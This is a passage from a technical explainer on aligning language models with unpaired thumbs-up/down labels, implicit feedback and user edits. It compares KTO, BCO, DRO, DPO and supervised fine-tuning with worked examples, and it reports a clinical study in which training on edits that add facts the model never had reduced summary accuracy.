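KTO replaces the money with a response's log-ratio, ρ(x, y) = log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), which is the implicit reward before multiplication by beta. Because the exponent makes training numerically unstable, Ethayarajh and colleagues use the logistic function instead, which also flattens out for large gains and losses. Two weights that the developer sets, one for good responses and one for failed ones, take the place of the 2.25. The value function and the loss are

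$$v(x, y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_{\text{good}}\; \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho(x, y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_{\text{fail}}\; \sigma\big(\beta\,(z_0 - \rho(x, y))\big) & \text{if the label is fail} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x, y)\big]$$

where λ_y is whichever weight applies to the label.

In the Denver example, the log-ratio is 3 for B and −2 for A. Let beta be 0.1, the reference point 1 and both weights 1. The good mark on B gives a value of σ(0.1 × (3 − 1)) = σ(0.2) = 0.550, and the fail mark on A gives σ(0.1 × (1 + 2)) = σ(0.3) = 0.574. The losses are 0.450 for B and 0.426 for A. Each label has its own loss, so the calculation also works when A and B answer different questions.

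In theory, the reference point z₀ is the KL divergence of the policy from the reference model, which is the average log-ratio of the responses that the policy itself writes. B gets credit only for rising by more than that average. If the policy drifted until z₀ reached 3, B's value would drop back to 0.5. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that a model can't make progress by bluntly raising the probability of good responses, because the divergence would rise too, so it has to learn what specifically makes a response good.

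Measuring the divergence properly would require the policy to write new responses throughout training, which is slow. KTO instead takes a small batch of stored examples and matches each prompt with the next example's response, so the Denver question might get a reply about baking bread. It averages the log-ratios of these mismatched pairs and replaces a negative average with zero. Four mismatched pairs with log-ratios of 2.0, 0.5, 1.5 and 0.0 would give the reference point of 1 used above. Every prompt in the batch gets the same reference point, and the researchers acknowledge that the estimate is biased.

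### Unbalanced labels and the comparisons with DPO

A platform may collect far more of one label than the other. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that the total weight of the good labels (λ_good times their number) is between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the fails (λ_fail times their number). With one good label for every ten fails and λ_fail at 1, λ_good should be between 10 and 15. They suggest giving the fails more total weight when avoiding bad outputs matters most, as with toxic text.

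These weights also affect what happens when people disagree about one response. On balance, KTO pushes the response's log-ratio up if λ_good times its share of good labels exceeds λ_fail times its share of fail labels. With equal weights, this requires a majority of good labels. With λ_good at 13.33 and λ_fail at 1, it requires only 7%. These weights make sense if the platform has lost most of its good labels at random. But if good labels are rare because the answers are bad, the same weights would make the model more likely to give answers that most people failed.

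The idea that pairs might be unnecessary came partly from a cruder experiment, in which Ethayarajh and colleagues ran a version of PPO on stored responses, with a reward of +1 for each chosen response and −1 for each rejected one. This method performed as well as DPO on every model except Llama 30B, though it was sensitive to its settings.

They then compared KTO with DPO on the same seven Pythia and Llama models, splitting each preference pair into one good and one failed response. GPT-4 judged the outputs against responses from the dataset. After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, significantly at 7 and 30 billion parameters, while the Pythia models showed no significant difference. DPO models without fine-tuning tended to give rambling responses, which may explain part of the gap.

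They also trained Zephyr-β-SFT, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, on UltraFeedback, a dataset of prompts with AI-scored responses:

| Training | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Hard reasoning (BBH) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 |
| KTO, both responses to each prompt | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 |
| KTO, one response to each prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 |

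KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO in mathematics is large, but DPO barely improved on the starting model, so the DPO run may have been unusually weak.

To test unbalanced labels, the team trained Llama 7B after randomly discarding up to 90% of the good responses. With one good response for every ten failed ones and λ_good set to 13.33, KTO still did better than DPO trained on all the pairs. They also trained Mistral 7B on conversations from the OpenAssistant project, keeping only one response to each prompt, which cut the data by 72%. KTO's win rate was 63.1%, compared with 60.0% for DPO trained on all the pairs. The margins of error were nearly four points, so this only shows that KTO did about as well as DPO.

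These labels all came from comparisons, not from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. A response counted as good because it had beaten another response to the same prompt, so hard prompts supplied good labels as often as easy ones. Keeping one response per prompt, or discarding good responses at random, doesn't change that. The experiments therefore show that KTO can learn without pairs, but not how well it works when labels depend on the difficulty of the prompt.

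Other researchers have since applied the method to diffusion language models, which don't write strictly from left to right. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) reports win rates of 65.9% and 62.3% on two test sets, as scored by an automatic judge.

### Binary classifier optimisation

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, turn the policy itself into the classifier. Their method, BCO, uses the implicit reward r̂ as the classifier's score, after subtracting a shift δ:

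$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}\big[\log \sigma(\hat{r} - \delta)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{fail}}\big[\log \sigma(-(\hat{r} - \delta))\big]$$

They connect this loss to DPO through an inequality. For any two numbers a and b, σ(a + b) is greater than σ(a) × σ(b). The reciprocal of the product is

$$(1 + e^{-a})(1 + e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-a} + e^{-b} + e^{-(a+b)}$$

which is larger than 1 + e^{−(a+b)}, the reciprocal of σ(a + b). Now let a be the good response's implicit reward minus δ, and let b be δ minus the failed response's. The shift cancels in a + b, which leaves the DPO margin. Taking negative logarithms shows that the DPO loss on a pair is always below the sum of the two BCO losses, so pushing the BCO loss down also limits the DPO loss.

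The shift matters because the limit can be loose without it. Suppose training has lowered the probability of both Denver answers, and the implicit rewards are −1 for B and −5 for A. The DPO loss is only 0.018, because the margin is 4. Without a shift, the two BCO losses add up to 1.320, nearly all of it from B. The best shift is the midpoint, −3, which reduces the sum to 0.254. With unpaired labels, BCO averages the implicit rewards of the good responses and the failed ones separately, then uses the midpoint of the two averages as the shift.

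Averaging each group separately also helps when the labels are unbalanced. Suppose good responses average 1, failed ones average −1, and there are ten fails for every good label. The midpoint between the two averages is still 0, whereas the average over all responses would be −0.82.

BCO and KTO differ most on responses whose implicit reward is far from the reference point, which is δ for BCO and βz₀ for KTO. The table shows the size of the upward push on a good response, before multiplying by β. The first column is how far the implicit reward is above the reference point.

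| Distance above the reference point | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.10 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

KTO's small push at −4 limits the harm when a user marks a bad answer good by mistake, but it also means the model barely learns from a correct label when the lesson is hard. BCO and KTO also differ when labels on the same response disagree. If 60% of equally weighted labels on a response are good, BCO's cross-entropy loss is lowest when the response is 0.41 above the reference point, because σ(0.41) is 0.6. KTO has no such stopping point and keeps pushing the response upward, though ever more weakly.

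Of the datasets Jung and colleagues tested, HelpSteer2 came closest to real labels. Most of its prompts come from real users, and each response has a helpfulness score from 0 to 4. The researchers counted a 4 as good and anything lower as a fail. For DPO, they paired the higher-scoring response to each prompt with the lower-scoring one and dropped ties. They trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion, and GPT-4o judged the results. BCO beat DPO on all four models, while KTO beat DPO only on the two with 3 billion parameters.

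One possible reason is that the threshold kept information that the pairs lost. When two responses scored 3 and 2, BCO treated both as failures, but DPO treated the one that scored 3 as a response to imitate. On two datasets of ordinary preference pairs, BCO only matched DPO, and KTO usually did worse than both. Even the HelpSteer2 labels were converted from scores, so the experiment doesn't show how BCO handles the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people choose to give.

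KTO and BCO also differ in the shape of the loss: KTO uses σ, and BCO uses log σ. When Ethayarajh and colleagues replaced σ with log σ in KTO, the mathematics score fell from 53.5 to 42.5. However, they kept KTO's reference point, which Jung and colleagues argue is the method's weakness. On stored responses, the average log-ratio tends to fall below zero as the policy moves away from the reference model, and KTO then replaces it with zero. A developer choosing between the methods should probably test both on their own labels.

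### Hard prompts and strict users

Whether a user marks an answer good depends on the answer's quality (q), the ease of the prompt (e) and the user's leniency (s). In a simple model, the probability of a good mark is σ(q + e + s). If q + e = 0, a lenient user with s = 2 marks the answer good 88% of the time, and a strict user with s = −2 does so 12% of the time.

In the opening example, a bad answer's implicit reward under the best policy is −0.93 on the easy prompt but only −0.16 on the hard one. KTO and BCO use the same reference point for both prompts, so they keep lowering the probability of failed answers to the hard prompt long after they should have stopped. The lost probability goes to other responses, which may be worse than the ones users labeled as fail.

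Jung and colleagues ran into this problem in an earlier version of their paper. They labeled a GPT-3.5 Turbo response in UltraFeedback as good only if it had the top score of 5. As a result, good labels came mostly from chat prompts, while fails came more often from factual questions and standard language tasks. To correct for this, they trained a small classifier to predict the label from the prompt alone, then weighted each fail by the predicted odds of a good label. A fail counts four times as much as normal if that type of prompt gets good labels 80% of the time, and a quarter as much if it gets them 20% of the time.

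When StableLM, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, was trained with plain cross-entropy, its answers beat GPT-3.5 Turbo's 12.2% of the time. The shift alone raised that to 13.8%, the weighting alone to 14.8%, and both together to 16.2%. KTO failed to improve the same model on two of the three datasets tested. The gains from weighting are modest, and the published version of BCO leaves it out.

Richemond and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, deal with difficulty more directly. Their method, direct reward optimisation (DRO), trains a second network to estimate V(x), the term that DPO cancels and KTO treats as constant across a batch. With r as the label or score, and with beta for the penalty strength that they call τ, the loss is

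$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DRO}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r(x, y) - V(x) - \beta\,\rho(x, y)\big)^2\Big]$$

V(x) should settle at 0.93 on the easy prompt in the opening example and at 0.16 on the hard one. A good answer would then score 0.07 above V(x) on the easy prompt and 0.84 above it on the hard one.

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO with KTO on T5 models, using Google's PaLM 2 as judge. DRO won 63.4% of the time at 770 million parameters and 57.5% at 3 billion. But DRO trained on the full numerical scores from UltraFeedback, while KTO used only whether each score was above the batch average, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of V(x). In a better test, which changed only DRO, replacing the separate values with a single one for each batch lowered its win rate over the starting model from 76.6% to 72.1%.

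A separate classifier can also learn how difficult each prompt is, because it has the prompt as an input. If the developer uses its score s(x, y) as the reward, a constant bonus for an easy prompt doesn't change the best policy. The predicted probability σ(s) works less well as a reward, because it rises much less when answers to easy prompts improve. Raising the score by 1 increases the probability from 0.50 to 0.73 on a harder prompt but only from 0.95 to 0.98 on an easy one.

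KTO, BCO and DRO have no term for how strict each user is. A developer who stores an anonymous user identifier with each label could add such a term to a classifier during training and leave it out when scoring responses. This works only if different users label answers to some of the same prompts. Otherwise, the developer can't tell whether a user who fails most answers is strict or just asks harder questions.

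### When most users say nothing

The users who click may also be unrepresentative. Suppose 80% of answers satisfy users, 1% of satisfied users click thumbs up and 4% of dissatisfied users click thumbs down. Out of 100,000 answers, the platform gets 800 of each label. The labels are evenly split even though most answers satisfied users, and over 98% of answers have no label.

Treating all those unlabelled answers as failures would be a serious mistake, since four-fifths of them satisfied the user. A similar mistake hurt training in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, where Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted Mistral 7B to individual users, using each user's past writing as the good examples. When they used other people's writing as the failed examples, KTO and BCO both did worse than supervised fine-tuning on the user's own texts across all five writing tasks, measured by single-word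 overlap with what the user wrote. Training penalised other people's writing even though much of it would have suited the user too.

Their remedy, C-BPO, treats other people's texts as a mixture of suitable and unsuitable ones. If α is the estimated suitable share, the corrected loss on the unsuitable texts is

$$\frac{1}{1 - \alpha}\,\max\big\{0,\; L_{\text{others}} - \alpha\,L_{\text{own}}\big\}$$

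where each L is the average loss from labelling that group of texts as failures. The user's own texts serve as a sample of suitable writing, so subtracting α times their loss removes the suitable part of the mixture. For review writing, the overlap score was 0.353 with the correction, compared with 0.319 for fine-tuning, 0.315 for BCO and 0.298 for KTO. The same approach could apply to unlabelled chatbot answers, though Ma and colleagues didn't test that.

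The proportion of satisfied users among the silent ones also varies from one kind of prompt to another. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, study signals such as copying an answer, which people do often with factual answers and rarely in casual conversation. They train one network to estimate the chance p that a user likes a response and another to estimate the chance t that the user would act on liking it. If the user does nothing, the chance that they liked the response anyway is

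$$\frac{p\,(1 - t)}{1 - p\,t}$$

If p is 0.8, the probability that a silent response is good is 0.29 when t is 0.9, but 0.80 when t is 0.02. In the second case, silence carries almost no information. Wang and colleagues use these probabilities to count each silent response as partly good and partly bad when they train the reward model.

They prove that the correction is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are right, and they report more accurate reward models in tests with simulated user feedback. Real logs are harder to interpret, because an 8% copying rate could mean that 80% of users liked the answer and 10% of those copied it, or that 10% liked it and 80% of those copied it. The two networks play interchangeable roles in the formulas, so the copying data can't distinguish these explanations. A platform could find out by asking a random sample of users to label their answer, as long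 as nearly all of them respond.

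## How does a corrected answer train a model, and when does it mislead?

A developer can use a correction, such as the Denver user's change from "100" to "95", as an example to imitate, a preference pair or a penalty to reduce. Misra and colleagues work out when each use trains a good policy.

### Three losses from one edit

Let y be the model's response and y′ the edited version. For supervised fine-tuning, the developer ignores y and raises the log-probability of y′:

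$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sup}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y' \mid x)\big]$$

For the Denver correction, this loss starts at 4.02, of which 1.61 comes from the token "95" and 2.41 from words the user did not change. Much of the training therefore makes the model more likely to repeat its own wording.

The preference loss is the DPO loss, with y′ as the chosen response and y as the rejected one.

The cost is the size of the edit, Δ(y, y′). Misra and colleagues use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of tokens someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The Denver edit costs 1, or 0.11 after dividing by the nine tokens in the sentence (counting each word, number and punctuation mark as one). The developer fits a cost model f that predicts this number from the prompt and the original response:

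$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cost}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(f(x, y) - \Delta(y, y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Reinforcement learning, with the usual KL penalty, then trains the policy to write responses with a low predicted cost. The policy can exploit errors in the cost model, just as it can with a reward model. To guard against this, Misra and colleagues analyse a method that gives each response the highest cost that any model consistent with the data would predict. They don't run this method because that cost is impractical to compute.

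Edit distance also measures the user's effort, not the seriousness of the mistake. Correcting a boiling point from "100" to "95" counts as much as deleting a comma, and turning a paragraph into bullet points could count fifty times as much. A policy trained only to reduce edit distance might learn the user's preferred layout long before it learned the correct boiling point.

### When edits behave like choices

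DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which describes someone choosing between two responses. A user who edits a response isn't doing that, since one of the two texts didn't exist until they wrote it. Misra and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model still holds if edits satisfy what they call the balance equation:

$$\frac{q(y' \mid x, y)}{q(y \mid x, y')} = \frac{\pi^{*}(y' \mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}, \qquad \pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-c(x, y)/\beta}$$

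Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user who gets y edits it into y′, c(x, y) is the average cost of users' edits to y, and π* is the best policy with the KL penalty included. The equation requires the probability of editing y into y′, divided by the probability of editing y′ into y, to equal the probability of y′ under π* divided by that of y.

Two texts can end up in the same record in two ways. Either the model wrote y and a user turned it into y′, or the model wrote y′ and a user turned it into y. The probability that y′ is the preferred text is the share of such records that arose in the first way:

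$$P(y' \succ y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x, y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, q(y' \mid x, y) + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\, q(y \mid x, y')} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{c(x, y) - c(x, y')}{\beta}\right)$$

The balance equation gives the last step, and the result is a Bradley–Terry model in which a response's score is its negative cost divided by β. (The formula printed in the paper omits the division by β, although it follows from the paper's definition of π*.)

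In the toy case, the model writes "100" 75% of the time and "95" 25% of the time. Suppose users change "100" to "95" in 80% of cases and mistakenly change "95" to "100" in 2%. Of every 1,000 answers, 600 then go from "100" to "95" and 5 go the other way, so "95" is the preferred text in 99.2% of the edited records. Users change an average of 0.8 tokens when the model writes "100" and 0.02 when it writes "95". The balance equation holds when β is 0.163, and σ((0.8 − 0.02) / 0.163) is 0.992, which matches the share of edited records in which "95" is preferred.

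It's easy to find a β that works for two possible responses, but with thousands, the same β has to work for every pair of texts, and there's no reason to expect real users' edits to be that consistent. For example, no β works if some people edit A into B, others B into C and others C into A, and nobody makes the reverse edits. Like the Bradley–Terry assumption for ordinary choices, the equation is an idealization that makes the theory possible.

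### What more data can't fix

Misra and colleagues also assume that, for any draft, the user's final version is the best response with a probability of at least γ. In the toy case, users change "100" to "95" 80% of the time and leave "95" unchanged 98% of the time, so γ is 0.8, the lower of the two.

This number limits supervised fine-tuning. The model learns to imitate the edited texts, and in the toy case 84.5% of those contain "95" (0.25 × 0.98 + 0.75 × 0.8). The best policy would write "95" 97.6% of the time, but collecting more records wouldn't get the model past 84.5%. If users caught the error only 30% of the time, the limit would be 47%.

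A developer can get past this limit by deploying the fine-tuned model and collecting edits to its answers. In the toy case, a second round would raise the share of "95" to 95.2% and a third to 97.1%. Misra and colleagues prove more generally that each round of editing shrinks the distance to the best policy by a factor of at least 1 − γ, apart from errors due to limited data.

In their analysis, DPO has no such ceiling, because it only requires the edited text to be better than the original. How much data it needs depends instead on coverage, or how well the logged texts represent the comparisons that matter for the new policy. Learning from cost also depends on coverage, and on the cost function being simple enough to learn. In all three cases, halving the target error takes about four times as much data.

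In theory, therefore, supervised fine-tuning works best when users usually correct responses fully or the model is already close to what they want. DPO works best when users improve responses only partly but the logs cover a wide enough range of responses. Learning from cost works best when the logs already include the kind of responses the best policy would write and a few features of a response determine how much people edit it.

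### Results on two writing tasks

To test these predictions, Misra and colleagues used two tasks, summarizing documents and writing emails from notes, from *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024). Each type of document has hidden preferences, such as "second person narrative, brief, show emotions", which the model has to learn from edits alone. Qwen 3, a language model with 32 billion parameters, simulated the users. A "strong" user edited each draft to satisfy every preference, while a "weak" user edited for only some of them each time.

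The researchers trained Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails. They then measured how much a strong user had to edit the model's answers across 200 new requests. The table gives the average edit distance divided by the length of the response, so lower is better. A value above 1 means the user changed or added more tokens than the response contained.

| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
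|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.946 | 0.945 | 0.511 | 0.492 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.538 | 0.930 | 0.416 | 0.454 |
| DPO | 1.079 | 0.827 | 0.337 | 0.337 |
| Both losses combined | 0.209 | 0.359 | 0.344 | 0.486 |
| Choosing among the three policies | 0.277 | 0.440 | 0.420 | 0.374 |

Consistent with the theory, supervised fine-tuning worked much better on a strong user's summaries than on a weak user's, where it barely improved the model. DPO did better than supervised fine-tuning with both weak users, but it made the model worse when trained on the strong user's summaries.

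The combined method adds the supervised loss, multiplied by a weight λ, to the DPO loss. It had by far the lowest edit distance on summaries. One likely reason is that DPO alone can lower the probability of both texts, as long as the original's falls further, and the supervised loss counteracts this. But the combined method barely improved on the untrained model on the weak user's emails. Misra and colleagues suspect that they chose λ badly there.

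Their last method keeps the supervised, DPO and combined policies and chooses one for each request while the system is in use. It picks the policy whose answers have needed the least editing on average so far, with an adjustment that favors policies it has rarely tried. Misra and colleagues recommend this method because its largest gap from the best method in any column was 0.159, the smallest of any method. The combined loss had a largest gap of 0.161, so the experiment gives little reason to run three models instead of one. The pattern was similar when a different language model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, simulated the user at test time.

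In these experiments, DPO and the combined method both produced models that tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers cut off the repetition before measuring. The simulated users' edits also changed only style and format, so they never depended on facts that the model couldn't have known.

### Why a small edit makes an informative pair

When DPO trains on the Denver correction, the shared opening "In Denver, water boils at" cancels exactly in the margin because the model gives those tokens the same probabilities in both texts. The ending "°C." also cancels if it is equally likely after either number, which leaves only the choice between "95" and "100".

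A model chooses a token by giving each candidate a raw score and converting the scores to probabilities. The difference between log π("95") and log π("100") equals the difference between their raw scores, so DPO pushes one score up and the other down by the same amount and doesn't push the rest. If the score of "95" rises by 1 and that of "100" falls by 1, the probability of "95" goes from 0.20 to 0.56 and that of "100" from 0.60 to 0.23. The combined probability of all other tokens goes from 0.20 to 0.21. In a real network the scores share parameters, so the update will also change other scores somewhat. When a user instead picks answer B over answer A, almost every token differs, so DPO spreads its push over all of them.

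D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested this idea with revisions by an AI. They had Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters answer 32,000 prompts, and asked GPT-4 Turbo to improve each answer while changing as little as possible. In a second dataset, for comparison, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a fresh answer to each prompt. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen response in both datasets, so they differed mainly in how closely that response resembled the rejected one. In a third dataset, Llama 3 wrote both answers and GPT-4 Turbo chose between them.

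The researchers saved the model 18 times during each training run and measured each version's accuracy on a set of hard questions with known answers. The table shows the best change, in percentage points, from the starting score of 41.45. APO-zero is a loss they designed.

| Preference pairs | DPO | APO-zero | Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised answer over the original | +0.55 | +7.65 | +0.65 |
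| Fresh answer by the stronger model over the original | −5.00 | −1.70 | +2.45 |
| Better of two answers by the model itself | +4.00 | +4.65 | +0.65 |

With either preference loss, revisions did better than fresh answers, which made the model worse. This is good evidence that unrelated differences between two responses can do harm. But the gain of 7.65 points required the new loss, APO-zero, and DPO gained almost nothing from the same revisions. Reporting the best of 18 saved models also inflates every number in the table. The average gain from revisions with APO-zero across all 18 was 2.93 points. On a second version of the test, revisions gained 5.05 points with DPO and 5.95 with APO-zero, so the choice of loss mattered much less there.

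APO-zero pushes the chosen response's implicit reward up and the rejected one's down separately:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sigma\big(\hat{r}(x, y^{+})\big) + \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x, y^{-})\big)\Big]$$

Suppose training has given the edited text an implicit reward of −1 and the original −5. The margin is 4, so the DPO loss is 0.018, the same as if the rewards were 2 and −2. The APO-zero loss is −0.26 for the first pair of rewards and −0.76 for the second, so lowering it further still means making the edited text more likely. That suits corrections, where the edited text is usually better than what the model would write. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues recommend a different version of the loss when the chosen responses are worse than the model's own, because raising their probability would do harm.

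The revisions weren't very small, either. On average, the original and revised answers were 1,108 single-character edits apart, compared with 1,258 for two answers by the same model. In one example, GPT-4 Turbo corrected a count of Paris restaurants from two to three but also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A person who changed only the wrong number would produce a much cleaner contrast, though the experiment doesn't show how much more a model would learn from it.

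Olmo 3's developers later improved their model by training it on pairs of unrelated answers, one from a large model and one from a small one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' fresh answers also came from a much stronger model than the rejected ones, but training on them made the model worse. One possible explanation is that Olmo 3's paired answers differed less in style because they came from the same family of models, but no experiment has isolated this effect.

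*RLHF-V* (2023), an earlier project, had people correct the answers of models that respond to questions about images. These models often mention objects that aren't there. Annotators rewrote only the segments that were wrong, and a variant called dense DPO gave those segments more weight in training. The extra weight matters most in long answers. Text before a correction cancels exactly in the comparison between the two answers, but the same words after it have a different context, so their probabilities differ slightly. Hundreds of these small differences can outweigh the difference from the correction itself. According to *A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2023), the dataset has only about 5,700 items.

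Meta also used human revisions when it developed Llama 3.1, though D'Oosterlinck and colleagues think the aim was to increase the difference in quality, not to keep the changes small. When annotators edit the response they chose, the developer can rank the edited response first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. The developer can then pair chosen with rejected as an ordinary preference, edited with chosen to isolate the edit, and edited with rejected for a large gap in quality. Editing also helps with a weakness of ordinary comparisons, where the chosen response may still be poor.

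### Partial corrections and personal style

Suppose answer A had also said that Denver is 2,600 metres above sea level, and the user corrected the temperature but not the altitude. Supervised fine-tuning on the corrected answer would train the model to repeat the wrong altitude. With DPO, the altitude sentence appears in both the original and the corrected answer, so its effect on training mostly cancels out. A developer who expects users to make corrections in a hurry has a reason to prefer pairs, or at least to check edited answers before using them as examples.

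Corrections to style can also conflict. One user may turn every answer into bullet points while another turns bullet points into prose. If a developer pools their edits, the model learns some average of the two. Even one person may want different styles in different contexts, such as an informal email to a friend and a formal one to a manager.

Gao and colleagues avoid retraining the model. In their method, CIPHER, a language model writes a short description of what each edit suggests the user wants, such as "bullet points" or "second-person narrative". When a new request arrives, the system finds the most similar earlier requests and adds their descriptions to the prompt. The user can read and correct these descriptions, and one person's taste doesn't affect anyone else's answers.

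In tests with GPT-4 as both the assistant and the simulated user, CIPHER reduced total editing over 200 requests by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails. A simpler version that kept updating one description for all types of document required 20% more editing of summaries than no learning. Gao and colleagues suggest that a draft confidently written in the wrong style needs more editing than a neutral one.

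### What an unedited answer shows

Most answers will come back unchanged, and their effect on training depends on which of the three losses is used. In supervised fine-tuning, an unedited answer becomes an example to imitate. In the cost model, it counts as a perfect response with a cost of 0. In DPO, the chosen and rejected texts are identical, so the margin is always 0 and the record has no effect on the policy.

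Suppose the model answers the Denver question 100 times and writes "100" in 75 of them. Users correct 30 of those and overlook the other 45. The supervised data contain 55 right answers and 45 wrong ones. DPO has 30 usable pairs, all of which favor "95". The cost model learns an average cost of 0.4 for "100" and 0 for "95". The 0.4 is too low, but the model still ranks the two answers correctly. None of the methods can correct the error if nobody notices it.

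Leaving unedited answers out of the supervised data would remove the 45 mistakes, but also every answer that needed no changes. The model would then train only on questions it had answered badly.

Gao and colleagues ran into a related problem. If CIPHER used a language model to explain an edit when the user had made none, the explanation would be that the user has no preferences. So when an edit is very small, CIPHER keeps the description of the user's preferences that it used to write the answer, assuming the description worked.

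They also had three people edit a small set of summaries to match a given list of preferences, leaving alone any that already complied. The editors changed 40% of CIPHER's summaries, and they still changed 23% when the model had been given the exact list. So an edit doesn't necessarily mean that the model misunderstood what the user wanted. The editors were also reading closely because someone had asked them to, and a developer can't assume that an ordinary user who copies an answer and leaves has read it as closely.

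### Edits that depend on facts the model never had

The most serious problem, which Jeong and colleagues found in clinicians' edits to AI-drafted notes, arises when the user knows something that the model doesn't. If a doctor adds a test result that came in after the draft, the model can't learn to produce that fact from its inputs, but it can learn to put a test result in that position whether or not it has one.

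Their estimate that more than 45% of edited notes contain such an addition is rough. A language model flagged 57% of the notes in their sample of real encounters. One of the researchers then reviewed 20 cases by hand and agreed with 80% of the flags, and 0.57 × 0.80 is 45.6%. With only 20 cases, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 33% to 52%, and even 33% would be a large share of a training set. Any notes the model missed would push the figure up.

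The researchers classify each edit along three axes:

- A *clinical* edit changes medical content, for example by correcting an error, adding an omission, cutting inessential detail, making a term more specific or changing how certain a statement sounds. A *non-clinical* edit changes only format or wording.
- A clinical edit is *grounded* if the model's inputs support it, and *ungrounded* if they don't.
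- A *global* edit is one that most clinicians would make, while a *personal* edit reflects one clinician's habits.

They couldn't release the real notes, so they built a semi-synthetic dataset from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital records. The task was to summarize a patient's stay from the notes written before discharge. Three small open models (Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion) wrote drafts for up to 5,821 admissions. GPT-5.5 then simulated a clinician's edits, using the summary a clinician had actually written as the source of any added facts. It revised each draft to match that summary, first in content and then in style.

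Nurse practitioners with hospital experience reviewed 25 of these edits, with three reviewers for each. By majority vote, all 25 were changes a practitioner might reasonably make. Twenty-one agreed with the clinician's summary, and the other four didn't change any medical content.

Jeong and colleagues then used the edited summaries for supervised fine-tuning. All three models' summaries became closer to the clinicians' but less faithful to the patient's records. On a 1-to-5 accuracy scale, Gemma fell from 2.32 to 2.14, Llama from 2.92 to 1.95 and Qwen from 3.39 to 1.94.

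To fix this, they had GPT-5.5 find the ungrounded edits and undo them before training, leaving the other edits in place. For Qwen, they also tried undoing only some of them, chosen at random:

| Training data for Qwen | Overlap in medical terms with the clinician's summary | Share of claims that the records support | Accuracy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.253 | 0.900 | 3.39 |
| All edits | 0.380 | 0.753 | 1.94 |
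| 30% of ungrounded edits undone | 0.382 | 0.783 | 2.21 |
| 50% undone | 0.372 | 0.811 | 2.40 |
| 75% undone | 0.376 | 0.828 | 2.72 |
| 100% undone | 0.371 | 0.880 | 3.32 |

Undoing the ungrounded edits restored nearly all of the lost accuracy and barely reduced overlap with the clinicians' summaries. Undoing only half of them recovered about a third of the lost accuracy, and undoing the last quarter made the biggest difference. A filter that misses many ungrounded edits could therefore leave much of the accuracy loss uncorrected.

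The second column, which measures how closely a model's answers match what users would have written, is almost the same in every row after training. Anyone judging the models by that measure alone would think the one that invented the most was as good as the others, even though the researchers had removed unsupported claims from the clinicians' summaries before making the comparison. A platform that tracks only how much users edit could miss the same problem, particularly if its users don't check every detail.

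Nurse practitioners also compared summaries by the trained and untrained models for ten admissions. The model trained on all edits wrote a summary less faithful to the records than the untrained model's in eight of the ten. The model trained on the filtered edits wrote one at least as faithful as the untrained model's in nine. Ten cases is very few, but the results agree with the automatic measures.

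The same filter can also undo personal edits. This gave Qwen and Llama their best faithfulness scores, but their summaries improved less in other ways, so some of the edits marked as personal were probably useful to everyone. GPT-5.5 matched the nurse practitioners' judgements of whether an edit was personal in only 13 of 25 cases, about the rate expected by chance. The practitioners themselves were unanimous on just 16. GPT-5.5 matched clinicians' judgements of whether an edit was grounded 75 to 80% of the time.

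Clinicians usually edit under time pressure, but in this experiment GPT-5.5 worked through every difference between the draft and the final summary. Its edits lengthened Qwen's drafts from an average of 107 words to 305, which is closer to a rewrite than a correction. GPT-5.5 also identified which of its own edits were ungrounded, which may have made them easier to find, although the main results largely held when Claude Opus 4.8 did the filtering. Some edits may have looked ungrounded only because MIMIC-III lacks a note that the clinician had seen.

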